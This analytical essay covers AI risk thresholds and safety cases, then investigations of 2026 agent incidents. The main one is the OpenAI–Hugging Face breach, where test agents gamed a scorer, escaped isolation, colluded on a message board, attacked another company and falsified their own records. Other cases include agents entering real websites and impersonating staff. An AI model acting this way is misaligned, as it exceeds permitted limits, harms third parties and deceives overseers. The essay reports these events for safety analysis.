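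In the invented ransomware case, 2% of attempts succeeded and caused $20 million of damage a year. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $10 million of extra damage a year. If AI affects only the success rate, the extra damage reaches that limit when the rate rises from 2% to 3%. The developer would set its threshold at the test score where experts expect the rate to reach 3%.

But if AI also lets each group make 50% more attempts, the damage reaches $30 million even if the success rate stays the same. Any increase in the success rate would then push the damage over the limit. A small change in one assumption can therefore move the threshold a long way, and the experts who estimated the malware step disagreed by much more than this.

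Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main objection to their proposal. Past incidents are scarce, and the evidence is divided between governments, which know more about potential attackers, and companies, which know more about their models. They also accept that developers may have to start with a few important scenarios, in which case the threshold will not account for the scenarios left out.

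They propose limiting how much depends on risk estimates. Risk thresholds should help developers decide where to set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and established principles of safe design. For individual decisions, developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. An estimate above the risk threshold might lead to further tests or require the company to notify its board or a regulator. If estimates improve, decision-makers can give them more weight.

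This is a reasonable answer as long as people treat the estimate as one piece of evidence. It also has the advantage of revealing assumptions that would stay hidden if people chose a level of ability directly. When OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it applied a limit on risk without giving a number, so an outsider cannot tell whether it meant a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. If the company had stated the limit, people could debate whether it was right.

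Developers would probably disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Developers would also have to agree on what to count. If each counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already cause, or are expected to cause, each could use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

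A fixed limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One proposal is to have different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one can easily steer the total, and to involve people from outside the company. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require each developer to set out its evidence and reasoning in a safety case.

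## How does a safety case use the deployment context to limit the question?

A safety case covers a model in one particular setting, whereas a capability threshold applies wherever the model runs. Most writers on the subject start from the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". For an AI model, that environment is the deployment context, meaning the users, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings it runs with. A change of context can invalidate a sound safety case even if the model stays the same.

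The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally checked designs against specific rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow the rules without examining whether its whole system was safe. In a safety case, the company has to argue that its system is safe, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

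### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an audit. The developer then gives an argument for why the evidence supports each claim.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence should be enough.

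A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. If a developer claims that a model can't write working malware because it failed a test, one defeater is that the testers gave the model too few attempts. The developer has to answer the defeater, perhaps by running more attempts, or admit that it remains open.

A safety case also has to define "safe enough". In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. British safety regulation instead uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the company keeps reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle helps even when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe. It is hard to see how, because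 almost no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing human extinction.

### A short case for a monitored service

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model that writes and tests software. The model runs on the company's own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company checks each customer's identity and allows one account per person. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and a monitor reviews each account's overall activity. The safety case's top claim is that offering the model this way for the next six months poses an acceptably low risk of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

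For the most dangerous abilities, the company argues that the model could not do the harmful task even if someone tried to make it do so. This is an inability argument, the first of four categories of argument in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The model can already help with simpler attacks, so the company relies on safeguards for those.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should be enough | Defeater |
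|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into well-protected systems | It solved none of 60 practice tasks, with ten attempts at each | The tasks are easier than a real attack, and the testers used a version that doesn't refuse requests | A customer builds better tools for the model than the testers had |
| The safeguards stop customers from using the model against weaker systems | Hired attackers disguised harmful requests in 1,000 ways, and the safeguards caught 970 | The company closes an account as soon as it catches a harmful request, so an attacker gets few chances | One person obtains many accounts |
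| Nobody can run the model outside the service | An audit found no way for outsiders to copy it | Every user has to go through the safeguards | A thief finds a way that the auditors missed |
| The model offers no other likely route to such an attack | The company and outside experts built a risk model | They searched for routes from several starting points | There is a route that nobody listed |

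The 97% catch rate is less reassuring if an attacker can use many accounts. If each new disguise has a 3% chance of working, an attacker with three accounts has about a 9% chance of finding one that works, and an attacker with 100 accounts has about a 95% chance. A disguise that works once may keep working, so the attacker may need only one. Much of the argument therefore depends on the identity check, which has nothing to do with the model's abilities.

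Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar case, but theirs relies mainly on inability. It covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The sketch includes a safety margin for a year of improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training that uses more than 10% as much computing power as the model's initial training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that it would be sufficient for a real model.

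### The same model in two other settings

Now suppose the company's own researchers use the model to run experiments. Internal use often gives a model more access than customers would. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI employees can connect models to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure. In the invented company, the researchers give the model their own permissions and switch off the filter because it keeps interrupting legitimate security work.

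The claim that the model can't break into well-protected systems is still true, but it no longer offers much protection, because the model doesn't need to break into a system when it already has the password. The claim about safeguards fails because the filter is off and the company designed the monitor to catch malicious customers, not a model that exceeds its instructions. The claim that nobody can run the model elsewhere is also weaker, since the model now has access to machines close to the ones that store it. The risk model covered what customers might do with the AI model but not what the AI model might do on its own.

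The company knows every user, so it has less reason to worry about a criminal with 100 accounts. But it needs a new safety case, with evidence about how the model behaves during long tasks and which systems the model can reach.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and designed new tests based on the failures. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when their tasks resemble real use, including how long the model works. A safety case for internal use would therefore be weak if all its evidence came from short tasks.

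If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, the claim that nobody can run the model outside the service becomes false. The claim about safeguards fails too, because users can run the model without the filter or the monitor. They can also retrain it to stop refusing requests or to become better at hacking.

Only the inability claim might still hold, and it would need a much larger safety margin. The company would have to test versions that it had deliberately retrained for hacking, and allow for tools that don't exist yet. It could no longer limit the case to six months, since it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded. If someone later exceeded the margin, the company could write a new safety case but could not stop people using the model.

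### Where the uncertainty goes

The safety case for the monitored service is limited to whether identified customers, using the model through this service, could cause one kind of harm in the next six months. This is narrower than the unbounded question of whether the model could ever contribute to a disaster, so a team can gather enough evidence to give a reasonable answer.

With an inability argument, the team also doesn't need to list every use. If the model can't break into well-protected systems, it can't do so for a criminal, a student or a bank. The team can concentrate on testing that ability thoroughly.

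The deployment context of a general-purpose model can still be very wide. Buhl and colleagues expect many frontier AI safety cases to cover widespread access, with users free to ask for almost anything. The context then limits how people reach the model and which safeguards apply, but not what they want to do with it. So the developer has to make assumptions about users, tools and surroundings, and check whether those assumptions remain true.

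| Assumption in the invented case | What the company monitors | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer has one account | Payment details and patterns of use that accounts share | One person turns out to control dozens of accounts |
| Customers' tools are no better than the testers' | The model's results on the 60 tasks, repeated each month with the newest tools | The model solves any of the tasks |
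| Most organisations repair newly published software flaws within a few weeks | The time they actually take | Repairs become much slower |

Safety engineers have long expected companies to keep their safety cases up to date. Feakins and colleagues note that in 2008 the safety researcher Tim Kelly complained about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody consults after approval. The problem is more urgent for frontier AI because models and threats change quickly. In response, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System in 2024. In a dynamic safety case, a change in an assumption reopens the part of the argument that depends on it. Touzet and colleagues cite the proposal in arguing that risk assessment has to be continuous.

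In the third month of the invented service, someone publishes a free tool that helps the model learn from its failed attacks. The company repeats the 60 tasks with this tool, and the model solves six. The inability claim no longer holds, so the company can't use the old argument to justify continuing the service. It might block the tool, design and test safeguards for the new ability, or withdraw the model.

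The company also has to notice the change in time. With monthly tests, a claim could be false for four weeks before anyone found out. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now has a system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a person or an automated system still has to give that instruction.

A dynamic safety case also covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The invented company might never have noticed that it was assuming its customers act separately. If a criminal group recruited 50 verified customers, each could ask for one small, harmless-looking part of an attack. Every account would belong to a different person, so the company's check for shared accounts would find nothing wrong.

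### Confidence in the whole argument

Suppose a fuller version of the case depends on ten claims, all of which have to be true. The company is 99% confident in each, and the claims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. Its confidence in the whole argument should be:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The company would need about 99.9% confidence in every claim to be 99% confident in the whole safety case. Touzet and colleagues raise this as a problem for safety cases and acknowledge that risk models with many steps have the same problem.

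The remaining 10% is the chance that the argument fails somewhere, which is a lot of doubt if the limit is very low. Even if there were no risk when the argument is right, the company would have to show that the risk when it is wrong is below 1 in a million per year to meet the limit that Buhl and colleagues use.

The independence of the claims is also doubtful. Touzet and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining confidence often assume it without good reason. One team may test several claims with the same methods, so a weakness in those methods would affect all the results. For instance, if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the results about its abilities, its refusals and the monitor could all be misleading.

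How much this matters depends on how the claims combine. When all ten must be true, shared weaknesses do little damage to the company's overall confidence. Its confidence that all ten are true would be 90% if no two claims ever failed together and 99% if they always failed together. If the claims failed independently, it would be very close to 90%.

A weakness shared by two arguments does more damage when one is meant to back up the other, as with the two barriers that relied on the same catalogue of attacks.

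Dependence also affects what a company should do when one claim turns out to be false. If the hired attackers in the invented case missed an obvious disguise, the company should re-examine everything else it concluded from their work.

### Can an argument for safety hide danger?

These calculations assume that the company has weighed its evidence fairly. In a 2011 critique that Touzet and colleagues summarise, Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe focus on supporting evidence and unconsciously disregard the rest. The finished argument can be so convincing that nobody examines the failures it leaves out. She thought the results would be better if authors tried to show that the system was *unsafe*.

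In the invented test of 1,000 disguises, an author who wants to support the claim might report only that the safeguards caught 97%. An author looking for danger would study the 30 disguises that worked, and might find that 28 of them used the same trick.

Touzet and colleagues add that even a sound safety case would not map every path to failure, because it isn't meant to. Safety case writers look for the minimum evidence needed to support their claims, whereas someone building a fault tree or an event tree follows causes and consequences step by step. Safety case writers also often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. In the invented case, "the model cannot break into well-protected systems" became "the model solved none of 60 practice tasks". That may be a reasonable substitute, but nobody could use it to trace how a real attack would unfold.

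Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to use risk models as evidence in safety cases, not to replace risk models with safety cases. This makes sense because a claim that no important route is missing needs the support of a serious search for missing routes. The search can't guarantee that the list is complete, but reviewers can at least see which claim remains in doubt.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They argue that writing down the reasoning makes its weak points easier for both the developer and an independent reviewer to find. For example, a developer that relies on a capability threshold has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough in the chosen setting, when it might otherwise have just assumed so.

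They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The practitioners' opinion is a weak answer to Leveson, since people with confirmation bias would also approve of their own work. Independent review is a better answer, but only if reviewers have enough time, access and expertise. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of review capacity among the problems developers and regulators still have to solve.

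Feakins and colleagues think the main problem is that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering practice behind it. They warn of "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision that people have already made. Much of the AI work they reviewed tries to justify a model at the point of release. They point out that aerospace engineers make an aircraft safe through careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

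They recommend starting the case before development and keeping it up to date until the system is retired. Their example covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons hazard, a developer might examine the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards for requests it still answers.

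A record like this is harder to write after a decision just to justify it, because much of the record has to exist beforehand. It can also help a reviewer notice when the developer stopped looking for problems. But it covers only hazards somebody has identified, so the wider search that Touzet and colleagues recommend is still necessary.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, which is close to what Leveson wanted. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that having both would be a mistake. A reviewer who receives only the developer's argument has to find all the objections alone, while a second team preparing a risk case could spend weeks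 looking for them.

### From release to training

The first safety cases for frontier AI were outlines. In 2024, Anthropic published what it called sketches of the argument structure, and estimated that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have also produced sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

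On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from releasing models to training them. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that such cases could easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

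A training run has no customers, so its context is mainly the test environments where the model works, the network around them and the people monitoring the run. The model also changes during the run, so a test of Monday's version may reveal little about Friday's. An inability argument is particularly hard to maintain because the run is meant to make the model more capable.

The developer therefore has to rely more on containing and monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this approach. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

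Several of the September guidelines are meant to keep the evidence trustworthy. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting levels at which this would block further progress. It also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise, training might teach the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose a useful source of warnings.

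The guidelines also include something close to Leveson's advice. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case, assess the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. This would make the case dynamic, at least for problems that someone notices.

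One person has a clear duty to argue against the run in the dissent report, but that person works for OpenAI, as do the leaders with a veto. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews. That could encourage leaders to take care, but it could also make them reluctant to report a problem late in an expensive run.

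By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process, and it had brought in outsiders to test some of the claims that such a case might need. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

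thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

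## What have investigations of frontier AI incidents found?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote the other after working on OpenAI's premises. The reports explain the same events differently, mainly because the investigators looked at different periods and asked different questions.

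### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to customers, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities.

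The agents were meant to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but from 8 July they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

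Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, while following up an alert about suspicious activity on its internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry by two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist. The team agreed seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, what their reasoning was, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question and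 set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the team reviewed came from 7 July or later.

The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

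Unlike the NTSB, the team had no legal power to demand evidence. It depended on OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR was allowed to say whether the removals mattered, and it stated that the report notes every important one. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited.

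OpenAI and the team had planned a two-day visit, but the team ended up making three visits totalling six days because each one showed how much was missing. The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
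| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with approximate times added and many shared files decoded | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but many events probably missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A detailed chronology, and the discovery that some agents had altered their own records |

To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the team took 100 random messages from the board on its second visit and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a broader set, which it had earlier chosen not to collect because that would take substantial time. On the third visit, the team repeated the check and traced 93 of 100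 messages to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a likely author.

Other investigators could copy this check, since it uses one set of records to measure gaps in another. It also made a large difference here, because the report would have contained nothing about agents successfully altering their records if the inquiry had used its timetable as the stop rule.

### Why the agents attacked

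Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw the agent has to use cannot produce the flag. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and within hours worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

The agents could probably have stopped once they had the flag, since METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got the flag. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to fool this nonexistent check. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many of them hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

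METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents objected. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

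The agents probably did not misunderstand their instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw. They discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it, so restating it more clearly might have made little difference.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

METR estimates that even the final set of transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, partly because some agents' computers had reset and lost recent records. The agents had also used other channels, which METR believes carried only a small share of their messages.

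The agents had also altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries about what an agent had run or what the computer had returned. All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful alteration might leave no trace. METR thinks it unlikely that this happened, because it would expect to see some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search being good enough to find those cases, and METR's first search for deception had missed the altered entries altogether.

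METR also had no access to the research model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could read what its agents had written but could not ask it questions or watch it attempt a task again.

Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered the other 5% of the attackers, to analyse them. It made several errors that the investigators missed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its analyses also tended to reflect the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first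 had made the behaviour sound *too* serious, partly because the other agents had approved it.

METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The main sequence of events is fairly well established, because messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's account support it. The percentages for motives are much less reliable, because they depend on an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

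### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

The evidence for the first factor is strong. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. But some unsolved tasks may be difficult but possible, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of impossibility from that of difficulty. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer.

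These factors were connected, although "confluence" suggests that they coincided by chance. An agent that persists with an impossible task has more time to search its surroundings, so it is more likely to find the message board. Like failures of barriers that share a cause, these factors will occur together more often than if they were independent.

OpenAI's account of training also makes the behaviour look less like a rare accident. In May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and started writing their own. The research model was in training during this period. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and that their more serious unauthorised communication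 had risen sharply.

Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took unauthorised control of the system, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI had not intended to teach this, but the scoring system could not distinguish it from a proper solution.

OpenAI had also seen warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, where they found another improvised message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. Incident response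 leaders did not realise at the time how important the communication between agents was.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight can make any warning look obvious, but staff had noticed the message board and recorded a decision about it before the attack. An investigator can therefore ask what they knew at the time and why they thought it safe to continue. The report does not give their reasons, and OpenAI is reviewing its response processes separately.

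### Different boundaries, different causes

METR's inquiry focused on what the agents did and wrote during one week. OpenAI reviewed several months of training, as well as its security systems and its staff's response. The causes each found largely follow from what it chose to examine.

| Question | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents cheat? | Many tasks were impossible, and agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their methods | Training had also rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing |
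| Why did they cooperate? | They found one another while looking for help, and many were inclined to help their "peers" | Training to work in teams had probably spread to situations where OpenAI did not intend it |
| Why did nobody stop them earlier? | Outside the inquiry | Controls failed, and leaders did not recognise early signals |
| What should change? | Outside the inquiry | Isolation, monitoring, training and incident response |

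Removing the impossible tasks and keeping agents from communicating, as METR's report alone might suggest, would help, but it would leave OpenAI with a model that had learned to get around obstacles in other settings. OpenAI's investigation also covered training and management, but nobody outside the company has checked most of its findings on them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess the company's investigation.

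OpenAI and METR also disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, while METR thinks learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Part of this is a difference of emphasis, since most of the agents in METR's sample were interested in both. But it still affects the remedy, because keeping solutions secret would discourage agents that want to steal them but not agents that want to learn how to deceive the scorer.

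The disagreement about altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but neither report confirms this. Future investigators, and anyone designing a monitoring system, would need to know which records an agent cannot change.

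### Other incidents in 2026

Several other organisations reported that agents had crossed boundaries during tests. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists a case that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a hacking evaluation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic explained that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions said it had no internet access and set no limits on what it could enter. The institute agrees about the instructions but also thinks that, as in the OpenAI case, the model kept pursuing its goal after raising a concern in its own reasoning. Fixing that problem would require changes to the model, in addition to better test instructions.

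*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises more cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, so even a developer that reports its incidents may find them slowly.

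The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the institute does not treat them as 19 separate incidents. Anyone comparing the two models has to decide whether to count actions, runs or connected episodes.

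On 13 November, the AI research organisation Epoch AI and the testing company Trajectory Labs each reported on three events from October. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on Epoch's live website, tried to break into it and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory directed them to a local copy of the site, they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory also described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, a cause that would not appear in any agent's transcript.

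Blocked tasks recur in these accounts. OpenAI's agents had flaws they could not use, Anthropic's had a form that would not load, and Trajectory's had answers that did not exist. This is good evidence that test designers should look for blocked tasks, but finding out how often such tasks lead to trouble would also require counting the ones that ended harmlessly. In OpenAI's July tests, for example, about 1,200 agents joined the main message board, out of at least tens of thousands launched.

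Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of comparison across many incidents from analysing the causes of a single one, and consider both still at an early stage for AI. Published cases are also a skewed sample. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 cases came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, perhaps only because Anthropic had published more. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

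Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without a company's help, but they have far less evidence. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects examples of agent activity on the public internet. In one, apparent agents searched historical newspapers through an unusual route, and the investigators could not identify the model or who was running it. They could describe what happened but had no instructions, reasoning or training records to explain it.

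### A scheme for analysing AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a more systematic way to look for causes, dividing them into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Cognitive factors concern how the agent handled the task, such as whether it misunderstood a request.

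Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the scheme shows how the two reports fit together.

| Type of factor | Example from the incident | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded unauthorised probing | OpenAI |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks, and messages from other agents | Both |
| Cognitive | Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their methods | METR and Redwood Research |

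An investigator who fills in all three rows is less likely to end the analysis at the agent's last bad decision. The paper also recommends what incident reports should contain, and what information developers and the companies using their models should keep for possible investigations. Records of an agent's actions might be enough to identify a contextual factor, but not to show what its training had rewarded.

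Some causes still fit these groups poorly, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which people made without a full picture of the danger. An analyst using Leveson's STAMP would find this cause more easily, by asking what feedback the people in charge received. For causes in the cognitive group, investigators should check an agent's written reasoning against what the agent did, because that reasoning can be incomplete or misleading.

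### Running an incident again

After an incident involving an AI agent, a developer that has kept the model can give it the same task again, change one condition, and compare the results over hundreds of runs. Investigators rarely have this kind of evidence in other fields. After the Tempe crash, for example, nobody could test what the operator would have done without a phone.

In the invented test from the first section, the agent used a stray password to escape its environment, and it escaped in 12 of 1,000 repeat runs. Suppose the company adds an instruction not to use any password it finds, and the agent then escapes in only three of 1,000 runs. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so the instruction probably helps. Because the agent still escapes in some runs, the company should also remove the password. An investigator with only the original log could have suggested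 both changes but could not have measured their effects.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment after July. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym, then compared its simple research set-up with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the behaviour could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the product set-up. This is strong evidence that the setting matters. However, OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the comparison does not show which one made the difference.

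The reduction is also relative. If 5,000 of 10,000 agents would attack something in the research set-up, 50 would still do so after a hundredfold reduction. In July, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board, so a few attackers might be enough to start a large incident. But 50 agents might never achieve what 700 did together. A test of agents working separately could not show whether a few attackers would be enough. The result is more reassuring about OpenAI's products than about its hacking tests, in which it removes some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

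OpenAI also replayed some of the recorded actions through a second AI model that reviews risky steps in its products, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Replaying a record is safer and uses fewer resources than rerunning the agent, but it reveals less about what would have happened next. A blocked agent might have given up or tried another route that is not in the record.

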